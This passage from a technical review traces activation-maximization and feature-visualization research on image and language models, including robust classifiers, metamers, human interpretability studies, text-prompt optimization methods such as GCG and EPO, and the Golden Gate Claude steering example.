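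The ImageNet classifier used to make these pictures was only 45% accurate, so here too accuracy was a poor predictor of how good the optimized images were.

Santurkar and colleagues also compared their pictures with those from BigGAN, then a leading image generator. On the Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier recognizes the pictures with confidence and they cover many classes, the robust classifier's images scored 259.0 and BigGAN's 233.1. On FID, which measures the distance from a set of real photographs, they did much worse, at 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial inputs, which often work on other classifiers as well. A high score from a second network is therefore weak evidence that an optimized picture is good.

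Robust training did not always teach the intended concept either. One robust network, trained only to tell horses from zebras, appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. When Santurkar and colleagues tried to use it to turn a zebra into a horse, the search did not produce a plausible horse. Blue sky was presumably a useful feature in that dataset, and small pixel changes could not remove it.

Engstrom and colleagues argue that their method avoids the problem of separating the network's contribution from the regularizer's. This is true during the search, but the human knowledge now enters during training. They also describe adversarial training as a prior, because whoever chooses the set S is training the network to ignore changes that people ignore. Adversarial training also produces a different network, so a clear picture of a dog from a robust classifier is not evidence about what the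 dog unit in an ordinary classifier responds to.

### Metamers

All these searches push a score as high as they can, so the results might be strange because the scores are extreme. A search that targets only normal levels of activity tests this. In the study of perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

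The researchers recorded the activity that a natural image produced at one stage of a network. They then changed an image of random noise until it produced almost the same activity there. They kept a result only if the match was far closer than the match between random pairs of natural images and the network gave both images the same label. They then asked people to sort the results into 16 categories.

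For ten vision networks with standard training, people recognized most metamers from early stages but performed close to chance on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did speech networks, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise. An input can therefore excite a network as much as a real photograph does and still be unrecognizable to people. Such inputs don't require extreme scores, although optimizing for extreme scores may make them easier to find.

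In every vision network Feather and colleagues tested, adversarial training made the metamers more recognizable. Training with random changes of the same size did not. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search on an ordinary network helped, but less than adversarial training. Even with adversarial training, people recognized late-stage metamers less reliably than natural images, and choosing from 16 options gave them higher scores than naming the object unaided would have.

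More robust networks did not reliably have more recognizable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognizability had a correlation of 0.73, but this came mostly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. The version that filtered out fine detail before shrinking the image had much more recognizable metamers than the version whose first stage was modeled on the visual cortex.

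Other networks' responses were more informative, because people usually recognized a model's metamers if other networks did. Feather and colleagues infer that each network is insensitive to some differences even though its task does not require this, and that these insensitivities are specific to that network.

### Searching at many resolutions

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) sought both robustness and recognizable images without adversarial training. They call part of their design an "anti-Goodhart" ensemble. Their classifier receives four copies of a picture at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, each with random noise and small shifts. It then combines predictions from many of its layers, because they had found that attacks on the final layer mostly do not fool the middle ones. The combining rule, CrossMax, first adjusts the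 logits so that no single layer or class can dominate. For each class it then uses the third-highest value across the layers, so one overconfident layer cannot determine the result.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan produced recognizable pictures by starting from a plain grey image and maximizing their classifier's output for a class. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one also classified the resulting apple as an apple, whereas apples optimized against either of those two networks were classified as apples only by the network used to make them. The new classifier also appeared to be robust, with about 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on the harder CIFAR-100. They proposed that a model whose adversarial inputs look meaningful to people will also be robust.

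The defense was much less robust than it had appeared. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) showed that standard attacks had failed because they followed the gradient, which CrossMax and the random noise had made a poor guide to nearby adversarial inputs. They replaced CrossMax with a simple average, computed each gradient over many random versions of the image, and tested the resulting adversarial inputs on the original classifier. For the classifiers without adversarial training, accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

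The optimized images were still recognizable, so recognizable images do not prove that a classifier is robust. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also had meaningful gradients but weak robustness.

The other half of the 2024 work has lasted better. It changes how the search represents an image and needs no special classifier. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, developed it into a method for drawing pictures with CLIP, the network that matches images with captions. They write the image as

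I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) )

where P_r is a picture of r by r pixels, r runs from 1 to 224, and "resize" enlarges each P_r to full size. The tanh function keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The search changes all the P_r at once to increase the similarity between CLIP's representation of the image and its representation of a caption.

The search can still produce noise, because P_224 alone can represent any image, but the step sizes change. The 1-by-1 picture is a single colour that affects all 50,176 pixels, so its gradient is the sum of theirs. If the pixels' gradients are all equal, the sum is 50,176 times any one of them, and if neighbouring pixels have opposite gradients, the sum is close to zero. Broad shapes therefore develop quickly and fine patterns slowly. The change of coordinates in *Feature Visualization* works on the same principle.

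Fort and Lakshminarayanan added the parts of the method one at a time, using a caption about the University of Cambridge. Optimizing ordinary pixels produced only noise. Adding random noise during the search gave a hint of structure, random shifts made building shapes visible, and adding all the resolutions produced a clear picture. Fort and Whitaker used 100 steps, shifts of up to 56 pixels and three CLIP models at once, although one model was enough. In the resulting images, energy fell with increasing frequency at about the same rate as in typical photographs.

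Fort and Whitaker still had to correct some results by hand. CLIP gives a high score to an image that contains the words of the caption, so they subtracted a multiple of the image's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to keep text out of the picture. They also subtracted "multiple exposure" to stop images from overlapping. Black and colleagues' generator had raised its score in the same way, by writing the number of turtles into its picture. A preference for broad shapes does not prevent this, because large letters are broad shapes. Some CLIP models also gave particularly bad pictures, and Fort and Whitaker could not identify why.

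### How robust the best classifiers are

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The robust networks come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest entry dates from 2024. The table lists the most robust network on each of three tests, next to the best ordinary network for the same dataset.

| Dataset | Largest change to any pixel value | Robust network, normal accuracy | Robust network, accuracy under attack | Best ordinary network, normal accuracy |
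|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Some of the gap in normal accuracy exists because the best ordinary networks have better architectures. When Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

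Accuracy under attack has risen far above the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10. But on ImageNet, an attacker who changes each colour value by at most four brightness levels can still make the best network mislabel about a fifth of the photographs it would otherwise label correctly.

### Was the concept or the search at fault?

Engstrom and colleagues got recognizable pictures by changing the network and keeping a plain search. Fort and Whitaker got them from an unmodified CLIP by changing the search. So ordinary networks contain enough information to draw a volcano or a street in Cambridge, and part of the problem was that searches favoured fine detail.

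A better search only makes noise images harder to reach, whereas adversarial training changes their scores. The metamer results suggest that the learned concept was more at fault than the search, since ordinary networks respond to some noise as they would to a photograph, even at normal levels of activity.

"Fault" is also not quite the right word for what the networks learned. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, many of the alien patterns are valid evidence of the class in ordinary photographs, and a network that ignores them classifies those photographs less accurately. The patterns become misleading only when someone optimizes them. More training of the same kind would not remove them, because they are not mistakes on normal data.

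Adversarial training can discourage them because the correct labels are known in advance. A change of four brightness levels never turns a cat into a dog, so every altered photograph can keep its original label. The method has no comparable way to label images far from any photograph. Robust networks often behave sensibly on those images anyway, as the pictures from Santurkar and colleagues show, but the training objective doesn't require it.

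## 2020–2026: tests of whether the images show what a unit responds to

People may recognize what an optimized image shows without learning how the unit responds to ordinary photographs. For example, a unit whose image clearly shows a dog's head might respond to dogs' heads, to brown fur of any kind, or to both dogs and buses. Someone relying on the image would predict the unit's response to new photographs well only in the first case. From 2020, researchers measured how well people make such predictions.

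### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two photographs and asked which one very strongly activated a certain unit of GoogLeNet. The other photograph had one of the unit's lowest activations. Participants also saw nine reference images that strongly activated the unit and nine that produced low activations. In some trials, the reference images were optimized with the method from *Feature Visualization*. In others, they were the photographs from the dataset that activated the unit most and least.

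The ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs they reached 92% and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that the photographs worked better. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with optimized images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only a single image, one that excited the unit, accuracy was 64% with an optimized image and 73% with a photograph. People who knew how such networks work did no better than people who didn't.

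Photographs might have an unfair advantage in this test because they resemble the photographs people have to judge. Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to explain how units behave on natural images. Supporters of optimized images had also claimed an advantage for them on this point, because they are supposed to isolate what causes a response.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested that claim directly. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch over a different place. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy excited the unit more. Anyone who knows what causes the response should be able to tell, because they know which part of the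 picture matters.

Participants got 60% right with no reference images, presumably because they could often guess that the main object mattered. Optimized images raised this to about 67%, and photographs and the other kinds of reference image gave 66% to 67%. Photographs therefore no longer helped more than optimized images in this task, but there was no sign that optimized images provided the special causal information that was supposed to justify making them.

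### Larger and newer networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether better networks have units that are easier to understand. They repeated the two-photograph task with 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. With optimized images, people tended to do worse on the more accurate networks. Optimized images were more helpful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the ordinary version, as the work on robust classifiers would suggest, but photographs were still far more helpful for both.

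They also made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. The reference images stayed the same, but the photographs people had to judge now came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, so they still excited the unit more than 99% of the dataset did. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the reference images were optimized, and fell sharply when they were photographs. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of extreme responses, so there was no obvious reason to expect different behaviour just below the top.

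Some of the accuracy in these studies also came from participants ruling out the photograph that resembled the images that failed to excite the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the most exciting reference images with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which contain little information about what excites it. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32. This shortcut inflates the scores, but it probably doesn't explain why photographs beat optimized images, because photographs also beat them when participants saw only a single exciting image.

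Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two tasks that people couldn't solve by elimination. People clicked where they thought a feature would respond in a new photograph, or described the feature in words. The features were directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each pattern of activity down into a few directions from a large set, with the aim that each direction has one meaning. Among 377 participants, the median clicking score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs, where 50 is chance, and between 71 and 80 for four more general models of similar size. One of these, DINOv2, had the lowest clicking score, but people were more confident in their descriptions of its features than in those for any other model. People can evidently be confident about a feature they have misunderstood. Participants saw an optimized image, photographs and maps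 of the response together, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

### Magnitude-constrained visualization

Poor results in these studies might reflect poor images, especially for newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the standard method gave images of a vision transformer's classes with much more high-frequency energy than photographs have. Their remedy, MACO, describes each of the waves that make up an image by a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). It fixes every magnitude at the average for ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases:

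φ* = argmax_φ E_τ[a(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ})))]

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. The transformation τ crops the image at random and adds noise, and a is the unit's activation. The search can rearrange fine detail but can't add more of it than an average photograph contains.

Fel and colleagues gave 174 people a version of the covered-photograph task. People did better with MACO's images than with those from the older method, which did not help significantly more than seeing no images. The study had no condition with dataset photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO's images help more than those photographs.

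The more realistic images also produced lower activation. The table shows the results for FlexiViT, a transformer, when Fel and colleagues removed parts of each method. "Distance" measures how much the internal activity an image produces differs from that of real photographs of the class, so lower is more realistic. The mask, MACO's last step, hides the parts of the image that mattered least during the search.

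| Method | Distance | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 572 | 5.12 |
| MACO without the mask | 618 | 5.05 |
| MACO without the mask or random crops | 680 | 8.18 |
| MACO without the mask, crops or noise | 707 | 11.7 |
| Older method | 673 | 3.22 |
| Older method without random transformations | 736 | 12.4 |

Removing the crops and noise more than doubled MACO's logit and made the images less realistic. The images that people found most useful therefore score well below what the same search can reach. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic image does not necessarily explain the network, and that an informative one may have to differ statistically from photographs, for example to show that a network relies on the wrong cue.

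VITAL, the 2025 method that matches an image's internal features to those of real photographs, does not use maximization. Görgün and colleagues compared it with MACO and the older method by feeding each method's class images back into the network used to generate them. ResNet-50 assigned the intended class to 99.9% of VITAL's images, but only 29% of MACO's and 21% of the older method's. MACO and the older method were designed to raise that class's logit, but they evidently raised other logits as well, often by more.

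In a 58-person study, participants also rated VITAL's images as better matches for their class names and described them more accurately. These tests mostly measure recognition, and a method that copies statistics from photographs of a class should do well on them. VITAL's success supports using it to get a typical picture of what a unit responds to, but it isn't evidence that the unit's maximum looks like that.

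### Different paths through the network

An optimized image can also excite a unit through a different path in the network than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that this is possible in principle by altering networks so that the standard method produced pictures unrelated to what the units did, while accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed almost the same. Because this requires tampering with the network, they then checked an unaltered one.

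If a network processes an optimized image of a cat the way it processes photographs of cats, both should activate similar units in each layer. Geirhos and colleagues compared this activity layer by layer in GoogLeNet. They scaled the similarity so that 1 meant an optimized image resembled photographs of its class as closely as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 meant it resembled them no more than photographs of another class do. The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

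Optimized images differed from real ones even in layers that respond to parts of objects, where an optimized cat had about as much in common with real cats as a pizza did. Some difference is expected in the earliest layers, which respond to colours and edges. Metamers show a related gap, since they reproduce a photograph's late-stage activity without looking like it. The comparison with real images covered only final-layer units in one network and one visualization method, which came from *Feature Visualization*, so other methods may do better. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the search from a photograph instead of noise and reports that the network processes the results along a natural circuit. Starting from a photograph helps explain why that photograph excites a unit, but it also keeps the search close to a natural image.

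### What the extremes leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from a maximum. Let f(x) be a unit's response, with lowest value f_min and highest value f_max. Suppose we know these two values and the inputs that produce them, and we use some rule D to predict the response to every other input. Always guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most (f_max − f_min)/2. The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any f, there is another function f′ with the same extreme inputs and values for which

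max_x |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

Knowing that f is a trained neural network, or that it always increases with its inputs, doesn't help. Even a linear score isn't determined by its extremes. With the weights from the earlier two-feature example, 2 and 20, and features that range from 0 to 1, the score runs from 0 at (0, 0) to 22 at (1, 1). Swapping the weights leaves both extremes unchanged but raises the score at (1, 0) from 2 to 20, so we can't tell from the extremes whether that score is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

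The theorem shows that optimized images cannot guarantee accurate predictions of a unit's responses, but it does not show that they are uninformative. Borowski and colleagues' participants did learn something from them. The theorem concerns the largest error over all inputs, so one badly predicted image is enough to break the guarantee. It covers any function in a broad class, while training may produce units that are more predictable than the worst case. It assumes that we know only the extremes of a unit's response, whereas researchers can also look at photographs or the network's weights. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

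### Units with several meanings

Some units respond to things with nothing obvious in common. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a GoogLeNet neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They call such neurons polysemantic and attribute them to superposition, in which features overlap. Gorton and Lewis proposed this overlap as a cause of adversarial inputs.

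A single maximum can hide the fact that a neuron responds to more than one thing. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 for a cat's face and 9 for the front of a car. If the two responses don't add together, the highest-scoring image contains a cat and no car. In a collection of street photographs, nearly all of the neuron's activity could still come from cars. The image would be recognizable and correct about the maximum, but it would not show what the neuron usually responds to. If the responses do add together, the best image combines the cat and the car, and may look like nothing in the dataset.

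The same problem occurs when a unit responds to different things with related meanings. A "grocery store" unit, for example, has to respond to both rows of produce and a shopfront. Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier methods blended such views into inappropriate mixtures of colours, parts and scales.

*Feature Visualization* proposes optimizing several images at once and adding a term that rewards differences between them. For one neuron, a single optimized image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The varied set included images without eyes, which suggested the neuron mainly responded to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and the neuron responded to one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. For another neuron, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars. But *Feature Visualization* warns that rewarding differences can also introduce unrelated details,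 including eyes, and says the method will never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself.

Olah and colleagues defend using optimized images to show what can cause a response, and dataset photographs to show how the unit behaves in practice and whether something else activates it. This is sensible, but participants in the covered-photograph task who saw five photographs and four optimized images did about as well as those who saw only one kind of image.

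Olah and colleagues tested GoogLeNet's curve detectors much more thoroughly. They drew artificial curves, rotated photographs until one detector stopped responding and the next began, and traced the weights that connect the detectors to earlier and later units. They also set weights by hand to build curve detectors that behaved much like the originals. The results supported the interpretation based on the optimized images. The detectors might still respond to some other stimulus, but only if it is rare or excites them less than curves do. A rare stimulus makes little difference on ordinary photographs, but a search that constructs its own inputs could still find it.

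## 2018–2026: optimizing text to excite units in language models

Activation maximization came to language models later than to image networks, mainly because text can't change in small steps. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, and does the rest of its computation on those numbers. The gradient shows how to change an embedding to raise a unit's activation, but a small change to the embedding of "green" gives numbers that match no token. As Bäuerle and Wexler point out in *What does BERT dream of?* (2020), a pixel can go from green to red through a series of valid colours, whereas nothing between the words "green" and "red" makes sense.

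Trying every prompt is not feasible either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁶ prompts of 12 tokens. Researchers have mostly either searched over blends of tokens and rounded the result to actual tokens, or used the gradient to choose which tokens to swap.

### Blending words and rounding

In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) first tried the simplest method, running gradient ascent on the embeddings and replacing each result with the nearest real word. The cosine between an optimized embedding and its nearest real word averaged only 0.24, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The replacement therefore changed the input a great deal, and the resulting text activated the neurons less than text found by an ordinary corpus search.

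A better method treats each position in the text as a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. The search adjusts the weights and gradually forces each mixture towards a single word. If q_v is the current weight of word v, the model receives a mixture with weights

p_v = exp[(log q_v + g_v)/τ] / Σ_w exp[(log q_w + g_w)/τ]

where g_v is random noise and τ is a temperature that falls during the search. Suppose three words have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the noise, lowering τ from 1 to 0.25 changes these to about 0.98, 0.02 and almost zero. The noise comes from a distribution chosen so that each word comes out on top with probability q_v. Researchers call this the Gumbel-softmax trick.

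Poerner and colleagues tried the Gumbel-softmax search on a small model trained on 566,435 image captions. One half of the model predicted the next word of a caption, and the other half predicted visual features of the scene. The search found five-word inputs that activated neurons more strongly than the best five-word sequences in the captions. For one neuron in the visual half, the best sequence in the captions was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", which produced an activation of 48.44. The search found "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", which reached 64.46.

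The optimized text packs in as many words that excite the unit as will fit, much as early optimized images repeated a fox's ears. It also gave Poerner and colleagues information that the captions could not. Inputs for the visual half rarely contained function words such as "a" and "and", which suggests that it ignored them. Some inputs for the language half included function words where grammar requires them, as in "stares to their" for a neuron that predicts "left". A neuron for "race" responded to both horses and motorcycles, but the caption that excited it most mentioned only a horse.

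The method did much worse on BERT, a larger language model that Google published in 2018. Bäuerle and Wexler started each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated the neuron, but the activation was often lower at the end than at the start. To find out why, they let the search change only one word. In one example, "hands" would have activated the neuron most, but the search had given it a very low weight early on. As the temperature fell, the only remaining options were three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron strongly. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the words with the most similar embeddings, so the gradient at one of those words would not have led the search to "for".

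When they instead searched for text that reproduced a whole layer's activity, they recovered much of the original sentence, especially from early layers. The relaxation can therefore work on BERT, but a single neuron may provide too little signal to guide the search. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) drops the requirement that the result consist of real words and presents its findings as a caution about interpreting single neurons.

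### Swapping whole words

The other approach only ever considers real prompts. If token u stands at position i, the gradient gives an estimate of how much the activation a would change if token v replaced it:

estimated change = (e_v − e_u) · ∂a/∂e_i

where e_u and e_v are the two embeddings, and ∂a/∂e_i is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. A single gradient computation gives this estimate for every token at every position. The search then picks swaps at random from those with the best estimates, runs the model on the resulting prompts and keeps the best one. This is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which came from research on attacking language models.

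The estimate is inexact because the activation is not a linear function of the embedding and embeddings are far apart. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) found that among the 1,024 best-ranked tokens, the swaps that raised the activation were spread almost evenly across the ranks, though the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The outcome also depends heavily on chance. When they repeated GCG from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically varied by 20% of the highest activation found in a dataset.

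### Anomalous tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, searched for prompts that maximized the probability of a chosen next word by optimizing embeddings while keeping them close to those of real tokens. To see whether similar tokens lay close together, they clustered the embeddings of the 50,257 tokens used by GPT-2 and GPT-3 and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. The same few strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

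When Rumbelow and Watkins asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat these strings, it often couldn't. It answered "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp". In other cases it replied that it hadn't heard, or returned an insult such as "You're a jerk." They then tested the whole vocabulary and found 374 problematic tokens, about 133 of which they considered truly weird. OpenAI appeared to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT within weeks.

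In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins checked that the models weren't simply failing on unfamiliar text. The smallest GPT-2 model repeated 89 of 100 nonsense strings after seeing three examples of the task, but only 18 of 85 anomalous tokens. GPT-J, a much larger model, repeated all 100 nonsense strings and 17 of the anomalous tokens.

Readers of *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* found a likely explanation. Several of the strings were usernames from a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together. The usernames were common enough in the text used to build the vocabulary to become tokens, but the text containing them was probably filtered out before the model was trained, so training barely changed their embeddings. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) later introduced an automatic way to detect such under-trained tokens.

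These tokens are valid inputs on which the model was barely trained, similar to images that would almost never occur, and a search over the whole vocabulary can select them. They are not a textual version of the fooling images, because the maximizing search did not output them.

### Fluent dreaming

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, combined word swaps with a penalty on improbable text. They searched for the prompt t that maximizes

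L_λ(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σ_i H_i

where f(t) is the unit's activation, n is the number of tokens and H_i is minus the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to token i after the tokens before it. The average of the H_i is the prompt's cross-entropy. This is the general objective for activation maximization with R(x) set to −log p(x) per token. Researchers working on images had to approximate p(x) with blurring or an image generator, but a language model estimates the probability of a text directly.

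The best λ differed between units, so Thompson and colleagues searched with eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), works as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient and list the 512 most promising tokens at each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt and swap one token in each copy for one from the list.
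4. Run the model on all the copies. For each of the eight values of λ, keep the prompt with the highest L_λ.
5. Repeat 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt, which helps the search leave local peaks.

The results form a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts for which the search found no other prompt that was more fluent and also excited the target more. The table shows points along three of these frontiers for the model Pythia-12B. Perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy, so a perplexity of 100 means that the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely ones. Twelve tokens of the model's training text typically have a perplexity of about 40, and a value of 365 is two standard deviations above the mean. For the word "grand", the score is its logit minus the highest logit of any other token.

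| Unit | Perplexity | Score | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "grand" as the next word | 47 | −2.25 | Community Center and Northwinds ISD, speaks during the |
| "grand" as the next word | 115 | 3.48 | Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its |
| "grand" as the next word | 1,481 | 4.87 | Care Store of Broad Fair Holdings Kona, speaks during its |
| Neuron in layer 17 | 30 | 0.13 | STV is the best format on TV, the radio and |
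| Neuron in layer 17 | 94 | 3.03 | Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or |
| Neuron in layer 17 | 7,854 | 3.62 | UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA |
| Neuron in layer 2 | 42 | −0.05 | HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting |
| Neuron in layer 2 | 82 | 2.59 | HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap |
| Neuron in layer 2 | 156,520 | 6.71 | OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent |

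The prompts for "grand" make sense throughout, since someone speaking at a new shop is probably speaking during its grand opening. Making prompts more fluent lowers the score more for some neurons than for others. The layer-17 neuron reaches 84% of its highest score with a prompt of perplexity 94, while the layer-2 neuron reaches only 39% at a similar perplexity.

Thompson and colleagues also ran the search 60 times on one neuron in layer 10. Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases that introduce an example. Ordinary phrases such as "for example" or "i.e." scored between 5 and 7.5. Higher scores came from misspellings and from combinations of triggers that a writer would use one at a time, including "for EX'd example" at 8.85 and "so for example" after a string of unrelated words at 10.13. Below 5, the neuron also responded to many unrelated prompts, so for this neuron a stronger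 response was a better sign of the concept. That did not hold for a neuron in layer 3, whose function remained unclear even at its highest activations.

Thompson and colleagues also compared optimization with sampling. For 50 random directions in each of seven layers, they ran EPO and searched 100 million tokens of ordinary text for the highest-scoring passage. EPO found higher scores when perplexity was not limited. When they counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, roughly the normal range, the ordinary text scored slightly higher, so the advantage of optimization for these directions came from unusual text. A better search might find fluent prompts that beat the dataset, because EPO often gets stuck. Its best score for the "example" neuron ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 between runs.

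### ContextBench and ADAPT

Later comparisons mostly use sparse-autoencoder features, which Colin and colleagues also studied in image networks. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on 205 such features from two language models. It also introduced two improved versions of EPO. One periodically uses GPT-4o to rewrite the current prompts more naturally. The other freezes the tokens that most excite the feature and uses a second language model to fill in the text around them.

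On about 95% to 97% of features, all three versions of EPO found prompts that excited the feature more than the best dataset examples did. They beat prompts written by GPT-4o on 97% to 99% of features, even though GPT-4o was given the dataset examples and a description of the feature. The version that fills in text around frozen tokens beat ordinary EPO on 60% of features.

The comparison included only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Graham and colleagues chose this range to match human writing, but a cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100. On the model that Thompson and colleagues used, that would be almost five standard deviations above the average for short passages of ordinary text. The models and text lengths differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but some of the winning prompts may be very unnatural.

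Some prompts achieved the objective in unintended ways. In one task, the methods had to rewrite a sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that "rash" became a more likely description of the plan than "sound". The objective measured only the difference between the two words' logits, and EPO increased it with a sentence about shingles and a headache, which made "rash" likely in its medical sense.

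Cardoso and colleagues compared four methods on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B. Their own method, ADAPT, builds several starting prompts by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then improves them with token swaps. It found a higher activation than GCG on 70% of features and than EPO on 79%.

They also tested whether a fluency penalty is needed to keep the prompts meaningful. Three people rated prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (obvious pattern). Adding the penalty to GCG did not significantly improve the ratings, and larger penalties lowered the activations. Even without the penalty, prompts that activated a feature more strongly were easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.65. Nearly all prompts with higher activations than the best dataset example were interpretable, although many were still gibberish as sentences.

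This differs from the results for images, where unconstrained searches produced static that networks classified with high confidence, and where Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between activation and recognizability even with a generator. One likely reason is that many sparse-autoencoder features respond to a few specific tokens, so a search that finds those tokens gets both a high activation and a readable result, and otherwise gets neither. A token is also a much larger unit than a pixel, so text has no equivalent of changing 150,000 values by one brightness level each. But the raters may have scored the prompts too generously, because they had already seen a description of each feature and its top dataset examples. Features for abstract ideas may also behave differently from features for a word like "little".

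### Golden Gate Claude

Researchers can also raise a feature's activation without finding a text that excites it. They run the model on an ordinary prompt and change its internal activity h partway through:

h ← h + αv

where v is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the push. This is called steering. It shows how a feature affects the model's output, whereas a search over prompts shows what excites the feature.

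In the best-known example, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One resulting feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in text in several languages. They had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, judge about 1,000 pieces of text that activated the feature to different degrees. The texts that activated it most strongly essentially all referred to the bridge, while those with weaker activations included references to other monuments and tourist attractions. On ordinary text, then, a higher activation meant a clearer example of the concept.

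Templeton and colleagues next fixed the feature at ten times its highest observed activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Fixing another feature, for transport infrastructure, at five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge.

In May 2024, Anthropic put a version of Claude with the bridge feature turned up online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. These answers are fluent and clearly about the right concept, but pushing the feature far beyond its normal range made the model bring up the bridge whatever the question was, rather than describe the bridge better.

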